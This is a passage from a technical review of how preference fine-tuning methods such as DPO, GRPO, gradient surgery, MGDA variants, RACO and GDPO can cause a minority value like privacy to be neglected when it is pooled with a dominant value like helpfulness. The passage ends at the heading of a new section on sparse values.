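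The experiment covered three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, and five sequences of training methods. Every sequence began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Some then added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. Here the reward favoured each group's answer with a probability equal to that group's share. All stages before the last used a balanced mixture.

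The agreement score is the fraction of questions on which a model chose the first group's answer, counting only questions on which it chose one of the two groups' answers. If 60 percent of the training answers are Democratic and the model chooses the Democratic answer on 75 percent of these questions, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The average amplification over the eight unequal mixtures that contain both groups' answers cannot exceed 25 points. The table shows the scores from the paper's appendix, averaged over the three models and three comparisons.

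| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Range | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | +13.2 to +17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | +13.6 to +18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | +1.1 to +15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −5.7 to +17.6 | −8.8 |

On questions in the training set, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and training sequence amplified the imbalance. The exception was Qwen on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO. The two sequences that ended in GRPO amplified it least. On questions outside the training set, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but less than the training data did in 43 of the 45 combinations.

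The effect also weakened when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, in both training and testing. Their agreement scores on the covered questions stayed close to the shares in the data, so the larger group still had more influence, but roughly in proportion to its share. After the two sequences that ended in DPO, the average imbalance was even smaller than in the data.

These results fit the odds formula in direction but not in size. For a 60 to 40 split at $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds by 58, so the model should side with the majority on almost every covered question. After SFT and DPO on 60 percent Democratic answers, Llama sided with Democrats on 75 percent. If labels fell independently across the 25 versions of each question, about 15 percent of questions would have had a Republican majority by chance, which could explain part of the shortfall. Incomplete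 training probably explains some of the rest.

GRPO departs further from its theoretical optimum. The researchers used it with no penalty for leaving the reference model, so the policy with the highest expected reward would always give the majority's answer. Yet the sequences ending in GRPO amplified least. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that once most sampled answers agree, their rewards hardly differ and the training signal fades. The minimum of a loss is therefore a poor guide to what a training run produces, which limits any explanation of neglect based on the loss alone.

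The agreement score itself magnifies imbalances, because it counts only a model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question would match data with 60 percent Democratic answers, yet score 100 percent. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, average amplification on the covered questions was smaller but still positive. The drop was largest for plain SFT, which left the models least confident in their answers near the balanced mixture.

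A second weakness is that the models partly learned which option numbers to choose. Reversing the order of the answers in the test usually reversed the effect of the training mixture too. So some of the measured preference was for higher or lower numbers, which happened to correspond to one group's opinions.

In one robustness check, the researchers diluted the opinion data with up to five times as many general-knowledge questions and trained the models with SFT. Amplification fell slightly at a one-to-one ratio but did not consistently fall further at higher ratios. This is what the local-split argument predicts, since unrelated questions reduce the opinion data's share of the pool without changing the balance of answers to any one question.

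The researchers also tested whether later training could remove a preference. They first trained Llama with SFT on different party mixtures, producing models that sided with Democrats on 0 to 99 percent of the covered questions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture made all of them neutral, while DPO on a balanced mixture left their preferences nearly unchanged. A model trained only on Republican answers needed 70 percent Democratic answers to become neutral. A model trained only on Democratic answers still sided with Democrats after DPO on 60 percent Republican answers, but sided with Republicans at 70 percent.

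The odds formula explains why balanced data has so little effect in DPO. An even split multiplies the reference model's odds by 1, so the optimal policy keeps whatever preference the model already had. Cancelling reference odds of 1,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ requires label odds of $1000^{0.1}$, or about 2 to 1, which is a split of 67 to 33. GRPO was even less able to undo a strong preference. The model trained only on Republican answers kept siding with Republicans even after GRPO on 100 percent Democratic answers, presumably because it almost never sampled a Democratic answer that GRPO could reinforce. So if a policy leans towards helpfulness on address requests when preference fine-tuning begins, equal numbers of opposing labels may not restore the balance.

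All of this evidence is about groups' opinions, so it applies to criteria for judging responses only by analogy. The researchers also chose the questions because the groups disagree on them. The findings therefore show what happens to a value when it faces direct opposition, but not how often that happens in a typical pool.

### Pooled criteria and the Borda count

With more than two possible responses, pooling also determines which compromise the reward model ranks highest. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reward models that lack some of the information behind the labels. They call this missing information hidden context, and one of their examples is the criterion an annotator applied, which pooled pairs omit. They proved that such a model ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory, if data is unlimited,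 comparisons are drawn evenly from all pairs of responses, and the model can give each response any score.

A response's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another response. The proof rests on the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum. Leaving out a small regularisation term, this means that for every response $a$

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

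The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of other responses. The left-hand side rises with the score $r(a)$, so responses with higher Borda counts must have higher scores. If a share $w_i$ of the labels applies value $i$, and each value ranks the responses without ties, the Borda count becomes

$$\sum_i w_i \times \big(\text{fraction of other responses that value } i \text{ ranks below } a\big)$$

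Here the shares really are weights, although they apply to ranks and not to how good or bad each response is.

Suppose there are three answers to the address request: one gives the address, one declines and suggests writing to the employer, and one simply refuses. They rank in that order for helpfulness, while for privacy the suggestion comes first, the plain refusal second and the address last. If we count each answer's pairwise wins and weight them by each value's share of the labels, the address scores $2w$ and the suggestion scores $w + 2(1-w)$, where $w$ is helpfulness's share. The suggestion wins whenever $w$ is less than two thirds, so the best answer for privacy can win even when privacy has a minority of the labels, if that answer is also second best for helpfulness. When helpfulness has 95% of the labels and privacy has 5%, the address wins easily. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal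 Lottery* (2025) presents the same pattern as a defect, with an example in which five people rank colours and red wins although three of the five prefer blue.

Rankings don't record how much each choice matters to the people affected. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that helps students apply to college, most of whose users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Including the information is a small annoyance to the majority and matters greatly to the minority, but training on pooled comparisons teaches the assistant to omit it. Similarly, a leaked address may do far more harm than an unhelpful reply. The paper proves that no method using only such comparisons can always identify the response that is best on average, although the Borda ranking agrees with average benefit when the hidden context affects all responses in the same random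 way.

Later papers qualify the result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats DPO as the same rule with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so what the reference model already tends to produce also affects the outcome. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicate responses can change a Borda ranking. In the address example, 19 differently worded plain refusals would be enough for the suggestion to win even at 95 to 5, because it would beat all of them on both values. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the reward model. This replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so a value with 51 percent of the labels on every comparison determines the whole ranking.

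Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Three values with equal shares of the labels can produce a cycle, but two values that each rank the responses consistently cannot if one has most of the labels, because its ranking then decides every comparison. The paper considers Nash learning, which trains a policy against competing policies without a reward model, as a way to preserve minority preferences, but this method preserves them only if no single response beats all the others. With a 95 to 5 split between helpfulness and privacy labels, the most helpful response does beat all the others, so Nash learning would not preserve the privacy preferences either.

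In ordinary preference data, many prompts come with only two responses. For these prompts, the Borda winner is the same as the majority winner, and everything else depends on how the model generalises from one prompt to another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such generalisation on HH-RLHF, whose comparisons are split evenly between a helpfulness subset and a harmlessness subset. They trained one reward model on each subset and one on both. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. They also measured how well each reward model predicted human judgments of helpfulness.

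| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred harmful answers almost seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. Neither a shortage of examples nor unequal shares can explain this, because the combined model was trained on all the harmlessness model's pairs and an equal number of helpfulness pairs. The harmlessness model is an unrealistic standard, though, since it judged helpfulness no better than chance. Another model in the same paper is a fairer comparison. It learned a range of possible scores for each response from the combined data. When the researchers ranked responses by the low end of that range, which penalises answers on which the two criteria disagree, this model preferred the harmful answer on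 13.4 percent of the prompts and was 66.2 percent accurate on helpfulness.

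## The view that larger datasets dominate and oppose the updates of smaller ones

The weights in the pooled loss determine where its minimum lies. Another explanation of neglect concerns the route training takes towards that minimum. At each step, the optimiser computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Gradient dominance occurs when one value's gradient is so much larger than the others that it sets the direction of training. Gradient conflict occurs when two values' gradients point in opposing directions, so that a step that lowers the loss on one tends to raise it on the other. On this view, the gradient from the helpfulness pairs in the running example is both much larger than the gradient from the privacy pairs and opposed to it.

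With batches of 64 pairs, the average batch contains 60.8 helpfulness pairs and 3.2 privacy pairs. About 4 percent of batches, or roughly six of the 156 updates in one pass through the pool, contain no privacy pair. In the other batches, the privacy gradient is noisy because it averages about three pairs, while the helpfulness gradient averages about 61. If per-pair gradients vary equally for both values, the standard error of the privacy gradient is about 4.4 times that of the helpfulness gradient.

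### One update with two gradients

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the average gradient is $(1, 0)$ for the helpfulness pairs and $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for the privacy pairs. Both gradients have a length of about 1. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, so they conflict. The pooled gradient is

$$0.95\,(1,\,0) + 0.05\,(-0.5,\,0.87) = (0.925,\,0.044)$$

With a small learning rate $\eta$, an update against a gradient $g$ changes the loss on value $i$ by about $-\eta\, g \cdot g_i$, so this update lowers the helpfulness loss by about $0.93\eta$ and raises the privacy loss by about $0.42\eta$. With 50:50 weights, the combined gradient is $(0.25, 0.44)$, and the update lowers both losses by about $0.25\eta$.

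If $w_h$ and $w_p$ are the weights of helpfulness and privacy, and $\phi$ is the angle between their gradients, the privacy loss rises whenever

$$-\cos\phi \;>\; \frac{w_p\,\|g_p\|}{w_h\,\|g_h\|}$$

For gradients of equal length at 95:5, the right-hand side is only 0.053, so even a slight conflict is enough to make the privacy loss rise. At a cosine of −0.5, the privacy loss rises unless privacy has at least a third of the weight. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the privacy loss falls at every step, but 19 times more slowly than the helpfulness loss. Dominance can therefore reverse progress on privacy only when the gradients also conflict.

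The condition also depends on the lengths of the gradients, which can differ even when tasks have equal amounts of data. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained language models with GRPO on several tasks, sampling each task with equal probability. In one run, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In another, the squared norm for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics, so its gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long. At that ratio, if the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is below about −0.17, their equally weighted sum opposes the gradient for harder mathematics.

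These large gradients did not mean that the model had more to learn from those tasks. Programming had the largest gradients of four tasks but one of the smallest gains in reward. When Wu and colleagues drew more examples from the tasks with larger gradients, average accuracy fell in five of six settings. The largest fall was from 69.7 to 66.0 percent. In that setting, accuracy rose by 0.4 points on arithmetic but fell by 4.2 and 7.2 points on the two harder mathematics tasks. Wu and colleagues did not test whether equalising the gradients would help, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the imbalance exists than that it harms training.

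In DPO, dominance tends to weaken as training proceeds, because the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in each pair's contribution shrinks once the policy orders that pair correctly. Suppose early updates have raised $m$ to 3 on a typical helpfulness pair and lowered it to −1 on a typical privacy pair. The factors are then 0.047 and 0.73, so 19 helpfulness pairs contribute a total of 0.90, compared with 0.73 from one privacy pair. The two values now have almost equal influence on the update, if their gradients are otherwise of similar length. The early harm to privacy lasts only if training ends too soon or if the early updates have moved the policy to a region that is hard to leave. Training often ends soon. For example, Vári-Kakas and colleagues made a single pass through their largest dataset.

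### Gradient surgery and the minimum-norm update

Averaging the gradients is a correct way to lower the average loss, so conflict between them is not necessarily harmful. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) accepts this and argues that conflict does harm when it coincides with a large difference in gradient length and with high curvature, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the update. The update then improves the dominant task less, and damages the other more, than the gradients imply. In the paper's two-parameter example, each task's loss forms a deep, curved valley. The optimiser Adam descends into one valley and stalls there, although the valleys meet at a point that is best for both tasks.

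Their method, PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes the part of each gradient that opposes another:

1. Compute each task's gradient $g_i$ from that task's examples in the batch.
2. Go through the other tasks in random order. Wherever $g_i \cdot g_j$ is negative, replace $g_i$ with $g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$.
3. Add up the altered gradients and pass the sum to the optimiser.

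In the example, the helpfulness gradient becomes $(0.75, 0.43)$ and the privacy gradient becomes $(0, 0.87)$. Each is perpendicular to the other value's original gradient, so a small step using either one cannot raise the other value's loss.

PCGrad also changes the task weights. In step 1, each task's gradient is an average over its own examples, so privacy has the same weight as helpfulness no matter how few pairs it has. A gain from PCGrad on unequal data could therefore come from the equal weights rather than the projection.

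The multiple gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, chooses new weights at every step. It finds the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce:

$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_i c_i\, g_i\Big\| \qquad \text{with } c_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i c_i = 1$$

For two conflicting gradients, the solution is $c_1 = \dfrac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}$, with $c_2 = 1 - c_1$. The longer gradient gets the smaller weight, and the update lowers both losses by the same amount. If the helpfulness gradient in the example were twice as long, the weights would be 2/7 for helpfulness and 5/7 for privacy, and both losses would fall by $0.43\eta$.

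The table compares the updates for the original example and shows the changes in loss as multiples of $\eta$. The projected gradients are weighted averages, so that the step sizes are comparable.

| Update | Helpfulness loss | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 95:5 | −0.93 | +0.42 |
| Weighted sum, 50:50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Projection, 95:5 | −0.71 | −0.04 |
| Projection, 50:50 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
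| MGDA | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Projection at 95:5 removes the conflict between updates, so the privacy loss stops rising. But the larger dataset still dominates, so the privacy loss falls 19 times more slowly than the helpfulness loss.

Yu and colleagues prove that one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step if the curvature and the learning rate are high enough and if

$$\cos\phi \;\le\; -\,\frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2}$$

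If the lengths are 0.95 and 0.05, as when each gradient is weighted by its dataset's share of the pool, the right-hand side is −0.10, and a cosine of −0.5 easily meets the condition. If the lengths are equal, the right-hand side is −1, and only exactly opposite gradients meet it. So the guarantee covers far more cases when one value dominates.

Neither method can resolve a direct contradiction. If annotators prefer one answer to the address request for helpfulness and the other for privacy, the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions. PCGrad then reduces both gradients to zero, and MGDA finds an average of zero. The policy keeps the reference model's preference, as it does when labels are evenly split in ordinary DPO.

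### MGDA-Decoupled

When one value is almost learned, its gradient is short, so MGDA gives it nearly all the weight and the update shrinks to almost nothing, even if the other losses are high. A common remedy is to rescale every gradient to length 1, but this discards information about which values are still far from learned.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues divide each gradient by its loss instead, and use the result only to choose the weights:

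$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_i c_i\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\| \qquad \text{with } c_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i c_i = 1$$

MGDA-Decoupled then applies these weights to the original gradients, hence its name. A value gets more weight if its loss is high relative to its slope, which is a rough sign that its optimum is far away. Comparing values this way makes sense in DPO because their losses are of the same kind and start at the same level.

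They illustrate the method on a problem with two parameters and two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = 20\big[\exp\big((\|\theta\|^2 - 1)^2\big) - 1\big]$$

Both losses are zero at $(0, 1)$, so a single solution satisfies both. Training starts at $(0.8, -0.2)$, where the losses are almost equal, at 2.08 and 2.16. But the second loss is about eight times as steep there, and the cosine between the gradients is about −0.74. The table shows how many steps Adam needed to get within 0.01 of the shared optimum. Group DRO raises the weight of whichever loss is high.

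| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA with gradients of length 1 | 319 |
| Group DRO | 823 |
| Equal fixed weights | 1,201 |
| Original MGDA | did not converge |

Conflict and dominance slow training here even though the two losses share an optimum, so the minimum of the pooled loss alone cannot explain the slowdown. Training with equal weights still reached the optimum, but it took 4.5 times as many steps. The problem therefore shows a delay, which becomes neglect only if the developer stops training before it reaches the optimum.

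Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on their four UltraFeedback criteria. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the highest-rated response to each prompt in the dataset. The table gives the net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Criterion | Gemma, equal weights | Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled |
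|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +5.9 | +6.6 | −53.4 | −52.0 |
| Honesty | +5.2 | +5.6 | −44.5 | −43.7 |
| Helpfulness | +19.1 | +19.4 | −57.4 | −57.1 |
| Truthfulness | +11.9 | +12.2 | −51.7 | −51.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled did better than equal weights on every criterion, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points. It improved overall quality over the starting model by 2.3 points for Gemma, the only statistically significant gain among the methods, and by 4.7 points for Qwen. The significance tests compared each method with the starting model, not with equal weights, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

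The experiment does not test sparsity, because the researchers oversampled the smaller datasets so that every criterion had its own pairs at every step, under both equal weights and MGDA. All four datasets also came from the same prompts and responses, and criteria such as honesty and truthfulness often agree. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains for values that conflict more. They add that a high $\beta$, such as the 0.5 they used, can reduce conflict, because it pulls every value's update back towards the reference model.

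### Training on values that conflict

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses data with much more conflict. Its method, like DPO, needs no reward model. The data consist of 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with one label for quality from human annotators and another for conciseness, which favours the shorter summary. The two labels favour different summaries in 60 percent of the pairs.

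Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, with weights $w_i$ that the developer chooses, and adds a correction:

$$g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

The numbers $p_i$ come from an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which searches near $g_0$ for the direction that most improves the worst-off objective. The constant $c$ limits the size of the correction. CAGrad often puts a large $p_i$ on the objective the developer gave little weight, so the new method uses the minimum of $p_i$ and $w_i$ to keep the correction closer to the developer's intention.

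In the two-gradient example with weights of 95:5, the correction comes entirely from the privacy gradient. Chen and colleagues used $c = 0.4$ for some of their models and $c = 0.8$ for others. At $c = 0.4$, the privacy loss still rises, but by $0.05\eta$ instead of $0.42\eta$. At $c = 0.8$, it falls by $0.32\eta$. The cap makes no difference here, because the formula rescales the correction to a fixed length and only that one gradient contributes to it.

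With unequal weights, a plain weighted sum generally improved the favoured objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. With 80 percent of the weight on quality, for example, RACO was the only method that also strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's preference for concise summaries. Across five weight settings, it gave better trade-offs than the weighted sum and AMoPO, another method without a reward model. At the start of DPO with equal weights, the two gradients cancel exactly on every pair with opposite labels, so joint progress has to come mainly from the other 40 percent of pairs.

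In tests of four models on safety data with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the two rival methods, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won 53 to 77 percent of the time in the eight comparisons where helpfulness had 80 percent of the weight. At equal weights, it won more than half of the time in five of eight. Its advantage was most consistent when harmlessness had a low weight, which is where RACO should help most if the theory of dominance is right.

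Chen and colleagues also prove that RACO can only converge to points where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. It can reach such a point faster, or reach a different one, but it does not make the developer's weights fairer. In the experiment on quality and conciseness, every pair had both labels, so the two values had equal amounts of data while their weights varied. The results therefore apply more directly to a value with a low weight than to one with few pairs.

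Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trace the conflict to the prompts instead. Their starting model was harmless in 46.7 percent of cases, and its helpfulness win rate against itself was 50 percent by definition. DPO on safety data alone raised harmlessness to 90.4 percent but lowered the win rate to 35.9 percent, while DPO on helpfulness data alone raised the win rate to 68.3 percent but lowered harmlessness to 30.0 percent. They found that when a prompt raises only a safety issue, safe responses tend to be unhelpful. More than 30 percent of the model's responses to such prompts got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses instead of 16 did not improve the distribution of scores.

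Their remedy is to rewrite such prompts so that they call for both values at once. The running example might become a request for help with a spreadsheet of customers, where a good answer leaves out their home addresses. Rewriting the prompts raised the two values' average score by 4.6 percent when they were trained together. But ordinary joint DPO on pairs picked from 16 sampled responses per prompt had already reached 99.5 percent harmlessness and a 54.4 percent helpfulness win rate, better than the starting model on both. Two values can therefore damage each other when trained separately and still improve when trained together. Much of the improvement may come from how the pairs were chosen, since the preferred response was the highest-scoring safe one.

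### Summed rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, one value can drown out another before the optimiser computes any gradient. GRPO gives each answer in the group sampled for a prompt an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. With several values, developers usually add up the rewards first and then normalise the sum:

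$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad r_j = \sum_k r_{k,j}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is the reward of answer $j$ for value $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the answers in the group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this normalisation can erase the difference between satisfying one value and satisfying two. Suppose a group has two answers, each given a reward of 0 or 1 for each of two values. If one answer satisfies neither value and the other satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer satisfies both values, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same.

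GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. It then normalises the sums over the whole batch to keep the scale stable. Before that step, the better answer in the second case has an advantage of 1.41, twice that in the first. Separate normalisation also stops a reward with a wide range from dominating one with a narrow range. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10 and privacy scores from 0 to 1, helpfulness accounts for most of the spread in the sum of the raw scores, while GDPO gives both the same spread.

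GDPO does not help when the values are directly opposed. Suppose two of three answers to the address request reveal the address and the third declines. The helpfulness rewards are then 1, 1, 0 and the privacy rewards 0, 0, 1. Every total is 1, so the group gives GRPO no learning signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues use the same pattern of rewards to show GDPO preserving the difference between answers. GDPO preserves it within each reward, but the normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero.

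In the first experiment, Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. In another, DeepSeek-R1 models solved mathematics problems and received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results for two of the models.

| Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls correct, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% |
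| Format correct, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME problems correct, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME answers over the length limit, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 10.8% | 6.5% |

GDPO's gains were smaller outside AIME, a mathematics competition, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few benchmarks. With three rewards for programming, models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO but produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

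Separate normalisation did not prevent the easier reward from dominating. With both methods, the 1.5B model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness at first declined. For a 7B model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long; only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Granting the length reward only for correct answers worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though overlong answers also rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. A developer who doubles the weight on privacy may therefore see little change if helpfulness is much easier to improve.

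### Rare rewards and amplified noise

A reward affects GRPO or GDPO only when the answers in a group differ on it. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, call such a group active. Under GDPO every active group supplies the same total signal, measured by the sum of squared advantages, so a reward that is active in fewer groups supplies less over the batch. For a reward that each answer earns with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is active with probability

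$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each response satisfies a value with probability $p$, a group of four contains both responses that satisfy it and responses that don't 88 percent of the time when $p$ is 0.5, but only 19 percent when $p$ is 0.05. So even if every prompt concerns a value, feedback on it can be sparse in reinforcement learning because the model almost never or almost always satisfies it.

The DARA method multiplies each reward's advantages by the square root of the ratio between the highest active fraction and that reward's own, up to a cap. If helpfulness is active in 80 percent of groups and privacy in 5 percent, privacy's advantages are multiplied by $\sqrt{16} = 4$. On the tool-calling task, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. After 100 steps, the 1.5B model's format score was 97.1 percent with GDPO and 97.6 or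 97.9 percent with the two versions of DARA, so most of the benefit was speed. Adding a third reward, for brevity, cut the format score by 2.7 points under GDPO but by 1.0 and 0.1 points under the two versions of DARA, which is clearer evidence of crowding out.

Normalisation can also magnify errors. If only one answer in a group of 16 earns a reward, the standard deviation is 0.24 and that answer has an advantage of 3.9. If eight answers earn it, each has an advantage of 1. A single mistaken reward therefore has the most influence when the reward is rare. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) makes the related point that with so few successes, often only one, the update is a very noisy estimate of what success requires.

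The problem is worse when the real differences are zero. A privacy reward model might score 16 answers to the spreadsheet question between 0.97 and 0.99 for no meaningful reason, and GDPO would stretch those scores to the same spread as its scores for the address request. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows for GRPO that, for a given amount of noise, the lower bound on the error in a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that when agents rarely complete their task, a tiny auxiliary reward can supply most of the variation in groups where every attempt fails, and normalisation then inflates it. DARA's correction would not treat privacy as sparse here, because it counts a group as active if its scores vary at all.

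Dropping the standard deviation is one solution, and in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* it turned catastrophic training benign. But when Liu, Dong and colleagues tried the same change, their 1.5B tool-calling model never learned the required format and scored 0 percent. *TRiMS* (2026) proposes a compromise for a single reward. It divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch, so a group with one rare success no longer has as much influence as a group with many. For a sparse value like privacy, this protects training from false signals but also weakens true ones.

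### Whether a tuned weighted sum does as well

Many of these methods beat a weighted sum of losses in the papers that introduced them. Two studies from 2022 attribute much of that advantage to poorly tuned baselines. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) found that simply adding up the losses matched PCGrad, MGDA and similar methods once training included standard safeguards against overfitting. The paper suggests that the specialised methods may help mainly by reducing overfitting.

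In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the weights as well. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language, and compared five specialised methods, including PCGrad and MGDA, with weighted sums across a range of weights. For Chinese and German, some weighted sum matched the trade-off reached by each specialised method. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned hardly changed, so the methods behaved much like weighted sums with fixed weights.

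The Romanian experiment comes closest to the running example, with 610,000 training sentences against almost 41 million for French, a share of 1.5 percent. On the test data, one weighted sum, which drew about 30 percent of examples from Romanian, was best for both languages. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did much worse. Xin and colleagues attribute the results mainly to how well each setting limited overfitting on the smaller language. Equalising the two tasks' influence, the natural remedy for dominance, gave Romanian too much weight for so little data.

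They also show that coarse tuning of the learning rate can easily make a comparison misleading. Searching a grid of three learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation in results as repeating a run with different random seeds. The computation needed for separate gradients was also better used to train a larger model. MGDA cut training from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second, while a model with four times as many layers, trained on a plain weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and achieved better trade-offs.

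Gradient conflict was a poor predictor of performance. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) counted how often pairs of tasks had gradients with a negative cosine similarity. Models with very frequent conflict usually performed poorly, as in early training, but below that level the frequency of conflict was only weakly related to performance. Conflicts often became more common towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. One would expect this near a good compromise, where any further gain for one task comes at another's expense.

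In one of their tests, a small model classified images from six sources, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Its average accuracy was 46.8 percent with equal weights, 48.0 percent with tuned weights, and 42.8 percent with either PCGrad or CAGrad. Merged preference datasets have a similar structure, because the prompts differ for each value but the kind of output is the same. However, Royer and colleagues note that the specialised methods were not designed for such data. On a dataset of faces in which every image was labelled for every task, all the methods were within about 0.1 points of one another.

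If every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), minimizing a weighted sum of the losses can reach any of the best possible trade-offs, given the right weights. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that fixed weights can miss balanced solutions. Royer and colleagues accept this theoretical limit but did not find it to be a problem in practice.

Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) partly reconcile the two sides in *AutoScale*. They trained models for analysing street scenes with 19 sets of fixed weights and recorded the gradients. The best weights gave the tasks' weighted gradients similar lengths. Conflict between gradients did not distinguish good weights from bad ones, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes the length of its gradient but not its direction. These results suggest that dominance matters and that well-chosen fixed weights can remove it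 without changing the gradients' directions.

AutoScale applies this finding. Early in a training run, it searches for weights that make the gradients similar in length, or that improve a related measure, and then uses the average of the latest weights for the rest of the run. The choice of weights can matter greatly. On one dataset with three tasks, equal weights did 10.6 percent worse on average than separate models, while the best of 20 searched sets of weights did 1.4 percent better. However, balancing the gradients does not guarantee good results. GradNorm, an older method that continually adjusts the weights to balance gradient lengths, did 12.1 percent worse than separate models on the same data.

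Most of this evidence against specialised methods comes from translation and computer vision, and the two 2026 studies of DPO had different results. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that specialised methods had almost no advantage over equal weights on criteria that mostly agree, while Chen and colleagues found a clear advantage on labels that mostly conflict. This fits the theory, but the second comparison was not entirely even, because RACO has an extra setting, $c$, which the researchers tuned for each model family. Both studies also had ample data for every value at every step, so neither shows how these methods would perform with 500 privacy pairs among 9,500 others.

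## The view that sparse values have too few examples to be learned

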